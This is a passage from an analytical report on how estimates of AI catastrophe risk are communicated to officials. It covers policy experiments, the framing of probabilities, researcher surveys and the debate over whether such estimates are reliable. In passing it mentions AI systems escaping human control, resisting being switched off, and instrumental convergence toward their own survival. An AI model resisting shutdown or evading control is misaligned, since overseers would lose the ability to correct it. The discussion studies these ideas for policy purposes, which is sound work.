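AI met the condition about parties better in the past than it does now. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) found that the parties often cooperated on AI policy in US states between 2019 and 2022. Neither party owned the issue yet, and legislators from both deferred to academics and other experts whom they saw as nonpartisan. Cooperation became harder as AI became linked to subjects the parties already disagreed on, and as legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones. An expert estimate may therefore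 meet less resistance in a debate about setting up a study commission than in one about licensing AI developers, even if legislators find it equally believable in both.

### Telling officials what the public thinks

Legislators have a motive to respond to polls, since voters can remove them. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested whether poll results change legislators' votes. They polled New Mexico voters about a spending proposal that the legislature was about to consider, and sent a randomly chosen group of legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

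Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter had much less success in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021). American politicians often misjudge what their constituents think, so the researchers invited more than 2,000 legislators to look at an online dashboard with opinion data for their own districts. Only about 11% did so, despite repeated invitations, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging their constituents' opinions.

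Timing may explain the difference between the two results. In New Mexico, legislators learned what their own voters thought about one proposal shortly before they voted on it. The dashboard covered many issues and didn't help with any immediate decision. The polls of September 2026 fall between these cases because they concerned a live issue, and one asked about a specific bill, but they gave national figures. A senator from Kansas can reasonably doubt that a national majority for a pause is good evidence of opinion in Kansas.

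Public opinion can also affect which subjects politicians talk about. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared weekly changes in 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag "#AI" and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Members of Congress posted about AI 6.66 times in an average week. When public posting was one standard deviation higher, they made about 1.5 more posts, an increase of 22%. A similar rise in posting by Congress went with only a 2% increase in public posts. This difference is some evidence that the influence ran from the public to Congress.

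Since the study wasn't an experiment, something else could have caused both the public's posts and Congress's. If a company releases an impressive new system, both will post about it at the same time without either influencing the other. Schiff therefore says we can't safely treat the relationship as causal. People who use the hashtag "#AI" also don't represent the public well, and probably include many who work in the industry.

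Schiff also sorted the posts by theme. A rise in public posts about innovation went with a 20% increase in similar posts by Congress. For ethics, a category that included safety, the increase was 13%. Only the relationship for innovation was clear, and Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence over how much attention Congress pays to the ethical side of AI. But Congress posted only about 400 times on each theme in three years, so the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects differ.

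Even a real effect on posting would only be an effect on attention, not on legislation. In his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) found that the public did not appear to shape concrete policy solutions and that experts still largely drove the AI agenda. He wrote it before chatbots made AI an everyday topic, so his findings may be a poor guide to how Congress responds to voters now.

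### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like Lee's on needle exchanges for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Officials would be randomly divided into four groups, and all would read the same short briefing about a pending AI bill, except for one paragraph that differed by group.

| Group | The paragraph that differs |
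|---|---|
| No information | Neutral background on the AI industry, of similar length |
| Median | The median researcher in a survey of 1,580 put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10%, with no deadline |
| Range | The same, with the addition that a quarter answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more |
| Narrative | A short account of how people could lose control of an AI system, without any probability |

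Comparing the median group with the group given no information would show whether the median has any effect. Comparing the median and range groups would show how officials respond to learning how much researchers disagree. They might discount the survey altogether, or they might worry more because a quarter of the field gave such high answers. The narrative group would extend the Schiffs' comparison, which measured clicks, to beliefs. All four paragraphs would be true or openly hypothetical, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone, and they could give everyone the full survey results at the end.

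After reading the survey results, officials would estimate how many researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and then give their own probability. The experimenters need both answers because, if only the first changed, officials would have learned what researchers think but decided that it didn't bear on the danger. A short comprehension test would identify officials who mistook the 10% for a share of researchers instead of a probability.

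The analysis should measure whether officials move towards the survey's estimate, not whether they become more worried. Suppose one official starts at 2% and another at 30%, and after reading that the median is 10%, they move to 6% and 20%. Both have moved halfway to the median, but their average has fallen from 16% to 13%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the survey had made officials slightly less worried. Researchers therefore need to ask each official for an estimate both before and after the briefing.

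Asking officials twice may lead them to guess what the experiment is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. They may also write 10% because they have just read it, which is anchoring rather than a change of belief. Asking again a month later, when the number is no longer in front of them, is a partial remedy. If the effect has gone by then, it probably wouldn't have lasted until a vote.

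The researchers would also ask how strongly officials supported several measures, from reporting accidents to halting the training of the most powerful systems. Later they would check the public record to see which officials had sponsored a bill, proposed an amendment or asked for a hearing. The Brazilian researchers waited more than a year before checking for reminder letters, and legislation is usually slower than that.

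The main obstacle is finding enough officials. When Jacobson and her colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to a survey about AI in December 2021, 129 offices took part, about 2%. An experiment that divided that many offices into four groups would have about 32 in each, and could reliably detect only very large effects, of about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. Strong evidence moved officials by about one point in the experiment with mayors and councillors. To have a good chance of detecting a shift as small as the one Lee found for modified food, researchers would need roughly 270 officials in each group, or more than 1,000 in all. At a 2% response rate, they would have to invite over 50,000 people, about seven times the number of state legislators in the country.

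They could reduce that number by dropping one of the groups, or by asking for each official's views before the briefing, which removes much of the variation between people. They could also include local officials and legislative staff, as Lee did, though county commissioners have little power over AI developers. Or they could email the briefings to every state legislative office and look only at the public record, which requires no replies. But if one office in ten reads the email, an effect of ten percentage points among readers shrinks to one point across all the offices, and the researchers would probably miss it.

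In-person briefings would avoid some of these problems. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes a field experiment in which state legislators were randomly assigned to receive policy research on pending bills. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had worked for a caucus in a Southern legislature, met about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. A researcher who briefs each legislator on some bills and not others can compare the same person's behaviour across bills, so even 75 legislators provide a lot of information. Several states consider enough AI bills in a session for a similar experiment to work.

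Legislators talk to each other, however, and often follow colleagues who know more about a subject. If a legislator who has read the survey mentions the 10% to a colleague in the control group, the difference between the groups shrinks, even though the survey has influenced both legislators. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole legislatures to each group, but they would then need many legislatures, and there are only 50 states.

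### Asking officials for their threshold

The experiment could also ask US national security officials at what probability of human extinction they would support particular measures, a question proposed in online discussions of AI risk. The person who proposed it suspects that the government would act with great force if it truly believed AI companies had a 25% chance of killing everyone. The question could test that guess. William Lawrence, the congressional candidate from Michigan, gave this kind of answer unprompted when he said that even a 5% chance of certain disasters was too much.

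The answers would show how much the exact survey result matters. If most officials would support mandatory testing at a 1% risk, it would make no difference to them whether the median researcher answered 5% or 10%, and they would only have to decide whether to believe researchers at all. If most thresholds were between 5% and 10%, the doubling of the median from one survey round to the next would matter a lot, as would doubts about wording and non-response. If officials wanted at least 50% before acting, no plausible survey result would persuade them.

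An official who cares about human survival can still have a high threshold, because she may doubt that the measure would work. Rearranging the inequality gives *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*), so the threshold rises as the expected risk reduction falls. Suppose she would accept a cost equal to 1% of the loss from a catastrophe. If she thinks licensing AI developers would halve the risk, she should support it at any probability above 2%. If she thinks it would remove only a tenth of the risk, she should support it only when the probability is above 10%. The researchers should therefore also ask how effective she expects licensing to be, or they may mistake doubts about it for a lack of concern about AI.

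People find it hard to name a threshold for something they have never considered, and many would probably pick a round number. Researchers may do better to give each official one randomly chosen probability, such as 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 25%, and ask which measures she would support if it were correct. They could then see at which probability support rises.

Serving security officials may be unwilling to answer. Former officials are easier to reach, but they no longer have to defend a decision to a minister or a committee, so their answers may be bolder than serving officials' would be. Legislators' answers would be easier to check, because they vote in public. If a legislator says a 5% risk would be enough to support a measure, later puts the risk at 10%, and still votes against it, a more accurate estimate is unlikely to change her vote.

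## How wording and format change what readers take from a probability

An official who accepts a probability still has to decide whether it is high or low. In November 2023, the hosts of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* asked Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom). She said she had to stay an optimist and would hedge on the side of lower risk, then gave 15%. Anyone who saw only the number would probably have taken her for a pessimist, because it is higher than the median estimate in every round of AI Impacts' survey.

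Other people have reacted differently to similar numbers. A Google DeepMind researcher who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more called that absurdly high, SMARTmania reports. In *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), an IT Brew journalist began with "Phew" because the estimate was "only" 5%, then wondered whether 5% was good or bad. They all understood the percentages but compared them with different things. Khan may have been thinking of colleagues' gloomier guesses, and the researcher of the risks that companies normally take. A civil servant who writes a briefing influences this comparison through her choice of words and statistics, even if she doesn't mean to.

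### Words and numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the CIA office responsible for the estimate, later told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. His *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes the episode and proposes giving each such phrase a fixed numerical range.

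Several institutions now do this, but their ranges differ. The table applies three scales to the quartiles of AI Impacts' December 2024 survey.

| Researchers' answer | Kent's scale | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | UK intelligence analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a quarter answered this or less) | No term | Exceptionally unlikely | Remote chance |
| 10% (the median) | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
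| 25% (a quarter answered this or more) | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely |

A minister who reads that AI will "almost certainly not" end humanity will probably stop worrying, though on Kent's scale the phrase covers a risk of one in ten. Reporting the results in words would also hide the rise in the median between the last two surveys, because Kent's scale and the IPCC's each use a single phrase for both 5% and 10%.

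Readers don't follow the scales very closely either. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the IPCC meant. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when volunteers could look up the definitions. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu and colleagues found the same tendency in 24 countries. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought answers closer to the intended meaning.

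If officials read such phrases as the volunteers did, a civil servant who writes "very unlikely" instead of "5%" to avoid alarming the minister could give her a higher estimate than the number would have. Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that people also assign higher probabilities to the same phrase when it describes a more severe outcome, which would make the problem worse when the outcome is human extinction. Officials who use one of these scales every day may do better than the volunteers, though Kent's colleagues were professionals and still disagreed.

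Phrases also direct attention either to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999) asked people to advise a migraine patient about a new treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, and others that this was "quite uncertain". People took the two phrases to mean about the same probability, but most who read the first recommended the treatment and most who read the second did not. The British government's 2023 paper on advanced AI used both kinds of phrase, "very low likelihood" and "insufficient evidence to rule out". An audience's view on whether to act would probably depend on which one a minister quoted.

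A word like "plausible" causes similar trouble in surveys. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war (cited in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The other 64% did not necessarily think the chance was close to zero. Someone who puts it at 5% might agree because 5% is high for a catastrophe that severe, or disagree because she only calls something plausible when she half expects it.

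### How officials respond to precise numbers

Analysts often avoid giving probabilities as numbers because they worry that officials will take them too literally. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested how numbers affect decisions, using survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants considered hypothetical decisions with the probabilities given either in words or as numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This suggests that numerical estimates make decision-makers more cautious, not reckless as critics had feared.

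Of the experiments on format, this one applies best to officials because its participants did that kind of work. It is less clear which choice about AI counts as the risky one. An official who sees releasing powerful systems as the risky choice might become more cautious about release when she reads "10%" instead of "a real risk". A colleague who thinks it is riskier to halt a profitable industry while China continues might become more cautious about regulation. Both might ask for more research, as officials did in 2023.

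In the same experiments, however, using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially those whose estimates were poor. Asking a minister to write down her own p(doom) before she sees the researchers' estimates could therefore make her more confident in a bad guess.

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer (2014) found that people take a precise estimate as a sign that whoever gave it is confident. The mean answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was 18.3%. The decimal is arithmetically correct, but it could easily suggest that researchers can tell an 18.3% risk of extinction from an 18.4% one, when most of them seem to have given a round number. Reporting the mean as "about 18%" would avoid that impression without losing anything an official could use.

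### Uncertainty and disagreement

Experts who admit uncertainty may lose only a little credibility. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues report five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that presented facts on subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming with or without a statement of uncertainty. In one, BBC News website readers saw different versions of a real story. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came from verbal statements, such as saying the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect on trust.

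This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give a minister a range, but those experiments used measurable facts, such as the number of unemployed people, for which statisticians can estimate the likely error. A survey about AI catastrophe contains two kinds of uncertainty, and only the sampling error, about one percentage point, is comparable. A press office could truthfully write "18%, plus or minus one point", but this would mislead almost every reader, because the margin describes only how precisely AI Impacts measured the average opinion of the kind of researchers who reply. It doesn't include the researchers' own uncertainty, which shows up in their disagreement.

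Readers may also react worse to disagreement among experts than to a margin of error. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on uncertainty in science communication and found that error ranges and probabilities usually had positive effects or none, while expert disagreement tended to have negative effects. So honestly reporting how much researchers disagreed in the AI survey may well lower officials' trust in it. Some loss of trust would be justified, because researchers who give such different answers can't all be good judges of the risk.

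### Why a consensus message doesn't fit

Climate communicators, by contrast, often tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested this message in *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2024), randomly assigning 10,527 people in online samples to read either a consensus message or a neutral text. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It raised their own belief in climate change by at most 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that most of these scientists also consider climate change a crisis made no difference.

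Lee's experiment with American officials had a broadly similar result. A sentence about experts' conclusions changed beliefs about what experts think more reliably than it changed the officials' own positions. A consensus message about AI would probably have the same limits, even if experts had reached a consensus.

AI researchers have no consensus on the probability of catastrophe. Estimates of 0.5% and 50%, a hundredfold apart, both fall well within the middle 90% of the 2023 survey answers. An official who would support licensing AI developers only if the risk were above 2% should vote for it if she believes the higher estimate and against it if she believes the lower. The 97% consensus among climate scientists is that people are warming the planet, and it doesn't require them to agree on how fast.

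An advocate can still create an apparent consensus by choosing a low enough threshold. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence. Summarizing this as "Most AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction" adds the advocate's own word, "serious", and omits the four in ten researchers who gave a lower probability or none.

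The false consensus among chatbots is also getting tighter. In Kauk's test, the standard deviation of their answers was 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. An aide who asks chatbots the same question each year could mistake this for growing agreement among experts.

Researchers come closer to agreement on whether society should give AI safety research more priority, which bears on policy. In the latest round, 72% thought it should, up from 49% in 2016, according to Portfolio. An official could report that as a clear majority, but researchers were divided on the speed of AI development. When AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% chose slower, and 29% chose the current speed.

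### One survey, five accurate summaries

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that early January 2024 headlines about AI Impacts' 2023 survey all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Editors could instead have used 16%, the mean answer to the same question, or written that nearly half of researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance. IT Brew called the 5% an "average", which many readers would take to be the mean, and responded with "Phew", a reaction that would have seemed odd if the reported figure had been 16%.

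The December 2024 round offers the same choice.

| Statistic | A sentence for a briefing | What a hurried reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle answer was 10% | A quarter answered 1% or less, and a quarter 25% or more |
| Mean | The average answer was 18% | At least half the researchers answered 10% or less |
| Share answering at least 10% | 51% saw at least a one-in-ten chance | 49% gave a lower figure |
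| Share answering at least 25% | 26% saw at least a one-in-four chance | 74% gave a lower figure |
| Change since 2023 | The median doubled, or the mean rose by two points | Both describe the same pair of surveys |

The mean has a use in decisions that the median lacks, even though very high answers pull it up. Suppose nine researchers are certain that a catastrophe won't happen and one is certain that it will, and an official has no idea which of them to believe. The median is 0%, but if she gives every researcher's opinion equal weight, she should use the mean, 10%, as *p* in her calculation. The median better describes the typical researcher.

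Neither the median nor the mean depends much on whether researchers can express very small probabilities. AI Impacts acknowledges that many answers of 0% or 1% might mean tiny fractions of a percent. Replacing every 1% with 0.0001% would leave the median at 10% and lower the mean by less than one percentage point.

Reporting the share of researchers whose answers reach a threshold avoids the choice between mean and median, but the threshold must be worded exactly. 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, but no more than half of those who answered the general question can have given more than 10%, because the median answer was 10%. Grace and colleagues write in one place that between 41% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe the same results as "at least 10%", the only one of the two wordings that fits the medians.

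Honest people could probably mislead each other most easily with the last row of the table. A campaigner could cite the median and say that researchers' fear of extinction had doubled in little more than a year, while an industry lobbyist could cite the mean and say that it had barely moved.

Because so many researchers give round numbers, the median was already close to jumping in 2023, when 47% of those who saw the general question answered at least 10%. If 53 out of 100 researchers answer below 10%, and those nearest the middle all answer 5%, the median is 5%. If four of those who answered 5% switch to 10%, 51 researchers now answer at least 10% and the median becomes 10%, while the mean rises by only 0.2 percentage points. If researchers also gave answers like 7% or 8%, the median would rise gradually.

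The real mean rose by about two points, so opinion shifted more than in this example. Across all three versions of the question combined, the mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. If the answers were as spread out as in 2023, chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly once in thirty tries. "Slightly more worried than in 2023" is therefore a fair description.

Government warnings that report relative changes in risk have misled people before. In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that certain contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) reports that many women stopped taking the pill and that the scare led to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year. Giving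 the absolute numbers would have calmed people in that case. For AI, "from 5% to 10%" is hardly less alarming than "doubled", so the remedy is to report the mean and the shares alongside the median.

The same researchers can also look like optimists or pessimists to a minister, depending on which of their answers a briefing mentions. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

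This kind of framing affects professionals too. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked doctors and others to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. They chose surgery much more often when they read that 90% of patients survived it than when they read that 10% died, which is the same fact. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials would respond differently to a 90% chance that humanity keeps its future than to a 10% chance that it loses it, but there is little reason to expect them to be less susceptible than doctors.

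### Experiments on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of existential risk from AI distract people from the harms it is already causing, as critics often argue. In the three survey experiments reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

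This answers the objection fairly well for members of the public, who can worry about two things at once. It is a weaker answer for officials, because their time is limited. A legislative committee that holds a hearing on extinction has one day fewer for a hearing on biased hiring software, even if its members care as much about bias as before. To test for distraction among policymakers, researchers would have to look at agendas and budgets as well as attitudes. The participants also read headlines rather than probabilities, so we can't tell from the experiments what effect a figure of 5% or 10% would have had.

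The 2026 survey at Harvard University did ask for probabilities, and it asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people who completed the questionnaire before and after the event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

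The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and people became more confident in their answers. Those who had previously heard little about the subject moved the most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
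| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for experts rests on two people, so it is weak evidence that expertise makes anyone more sceptical. The result for newcomers is more convincing but also has problems. People rated their prior familiarity only after the event, and after listening to a specialist for an hour, some may have decided they had known less than they thought. There was no comparison group, and a few people may have given higher answers because they felt the speaker expected it. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, so the speaker helped measure whether he had persuaded the audience.

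The median also jumped in the Harvard results, where participants chose from seven ranges. It moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, a rise of 20 points if each range counts as its midpoint. But 61% of participants didn't change their answer, and the mean rose by only about six points. A headline based on the median would make the event sound about three times as persuasive as one based on the mean.

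Legislators who have never worked on AI probably resemble the newcomers in having few settled opinions to defend. The climate message in the 27-country study also had more effect on people who were less familiar with it, and American state legislators engaged more with emails about AI where their states had not yet legislated. These results make it fairly likely that information about AI risk moves officials most when they first encounter it. But the average change of 12 points among 15 newcomers is a poor guide to how far a minister would move after reading one line in a briefing. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on extinction and heard a full argument, while the minister has advisers, colleagues and lobbyists to tell her why that line might be wrong.

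### A summary for a minister

A civil servant with room for one paragraph could write something like this:

> In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and about one in ten replied. They estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The middle answer was 10%, but a quarter said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. The question set no deadline. Researchers seem slightly more worried than in 2023. The estimates are informed guesses about something that has never happened, and we can't check their accuracy. Most respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but they were evenly divided over whether AI development should speed up or slow down. The survey doesn't show which policies would reduce the risk.

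The long description of the outcome is awkward, but AI Impacts warns that the shorthand "risk of extinction" can mislead. The minister also can't tell from the paragraph whether 10% is high. The civil servant could add a comparison, but comparing the risk to that of an aeroplane exploding would make it look intolerable, and listing it with rare accidents could make the estimate look absurd. She would do better to put the comparison in a separate sentence, under her own name, so the minister can see that it is advice and not part of the survey's findings.

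If the minister's office cuts the paragraph to one sentence, that sentence should give the range rather than the median. "A quarter of AI researchers put the chance at 1% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more" is harder to remember than "10%", and it lets a minister pick the end she prefers. But she would at least know that a quarter of researchers gave estimates at the other end, and that her opponents could quote them.

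## Whether these probabilities are reliable enough for policy

The estimates are informed guesses, and two Princeton computer scientists argue that governments should not act on them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that putting a number on a guess makes it look better founded than it is. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as a guide for companies.

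They argue that a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to how often similar things have happened, deducing it from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgment because of her track record. They argue that none of these works for extinction, that the published estimates are probably too high, and that a government needs better reasons before it restricts anyone's freedom.

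### Past cases and theory

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases used to estimate the probability. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgment, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which is acceptable to an insurer. The choice is more open to dispute for political events. A Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. We can't learn from any of these cases whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

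Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that governments face other dangers with no good reference class, such as nuclear escalation. She cites the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting a modern American election from those held before 1804. Governments still have to think about escalation, so the lack of a reference class can't be enough reason to ignore a risk.

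Her other example, Metaculus forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, is less helpful because the forecasters had far more evidence than anyone forecasting extinction. They put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before it happened, while some commentators were still ruling it out. The forecasters could see the troops at the border, and Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014.

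A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, researchers have tried to estimate how much computing a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

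A forecaster can also break the problem into steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong. If she gives each a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is about 3%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. Two sensible people could easily differ that much on every step, and no theory would settle who was right. But an official can at least see which steps they disagree on.

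Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that one-off events can have probabilities even without a theory. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and they have heard arguments that AI might be different. They have to weigh these somehow, and a percentage expresses the result more clearly than "unlikely" does. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree in principle, but they think the evidence behind these particular percentages is too poor for a government to use.

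### Guesses that differ a hundredfold

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates at least 100 times higher than those of the lowest quarter of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the participants' reasons and found no quantitative models, only the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

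Alexander thinks critics misunderstand why people quote experts' probabilities. He compares quoting Bengio's 20% estimate of an AI catastrophe to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming, because it tells the listener that a knowledgeable person found some arguments convincing, and she can go and read them. That is a fair defence of quoting Bengio, but a minister who looks up the climatologists' reasons will find measurements and models that other scientists have tested. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the Tournament, its participants' reasons are ideas she could have had herself.

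Some of the disagreement has identifiable causes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that people can simply switch off a system that misbehaves. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like their own survival.

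Perhaps some experts give low estimates because they haven't come across the arguments. But people who worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come first. And most of the safety researchers Field surveyed came from a single AI safety fellowship. The survey is more useful for showing what the experts disagree about. Engineers can't test whether 1% is a better estimate than 10%, but they can test specific disagreements, such as whether a system resists being switched off.

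Hickman argues that numbers help people discover such differences. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and a colleague who puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate of the risk to one in a thousand.

The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If she sees a 1% chance of an attack after which she would put the risk at one in a thousand, her current estimate should be at least one in 100,000, ten times the one she gave. Hickman also calls her change of mind tenfold when it is a thousandfold. Numbers do make reasoning easier to check, since nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had said "very unlikely". But if someone at a forecasting platform can be wrong by a factor of 100, a busy minister probably will be too.

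### Keeping score on rare events

People often trust forecasters who can't fully explain their estimates because those forecasters have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections is no reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, just as it wouldn't make us believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. They also argue that we can't tell from a record on ordinary questions whether someone overestimates very small risks.

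Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. Forecaster F always reports that probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% even to a one-in-a-million event. Their logarithmic score for each forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that happened scores about −0.1, and one who gave it 1% scores about −4.6. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each need to make around 100 million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better score. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, they would each need about a trillion.

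These numbers are so large because F and G answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Most of the difference between their scores comes from who happened to get questions about more predictable events. G also gives perfect answers to 99% of her questions, because only 1% have a true probability below her minimum.

To catch G, an organiser would ask both forecasters the same questions, all about rare events. By this report's own calculation, about 1,100 questions would be enough if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1%.

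The average true probability is 0.5%, but G always answers 1%. Each time an event doesn't happen, F gains about 0.005 points on G. About once in 200 questions an event does happen, and F loses about half a point to G on average because she gave it the lower probability. Over 1,000 questions, F gains about 5 points and loses about 2.5, so she should finish about 2.5 points ahead. Luck typically shifts that result by about 1.6 points (one standard deviation).

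To have a 95% chance of winning, F needs an expected lead of about 1.645 standard deviations. If *N* is the number of questions and ε is G's minimum, the expected lead is *N*ε/4 and the standard deviation is √(*N*ε/4). This gives *N* ≈ 1.645² × 4/ε, or about 1,100 when ε is 0.01. Allowing for the lopsided effect of the few events that happen raises *N* to perhaps 1,400. The same method gives the other numbers in the table.

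| True probabilities, spread evenly | Separate questions for F and G | Same questions for both |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 100% | About 2 billion | About 110,000 |
| From 0 to 1% | About 100,000 | About 1,100 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of 100 million is for separate questions across the full range. It is an order-of-magnitude estimate that leaves out constant factors, which raise it to about 2 billion. With the same rare-event questions, the Brier score needs only about 800 of them.

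So they go too far when they call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable". There is an even simpler check. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, she is probably overestimating, because at least one would happen about 95% of the time if she were right. The check is harder for smaller risks, since testing estimates of one in 10,000 the same way would take about 30,000 events.

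But a forecaster who passed such a test with questions about coups, bank failures and earthquakes might still know nothing about extinction from AI. Her skill at judging those risks comes from knowing what makes them more or less likely, and much of that knowledge may not help her judge the risk from AI. Adding more questions about other events will not solve this problem, so this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds.

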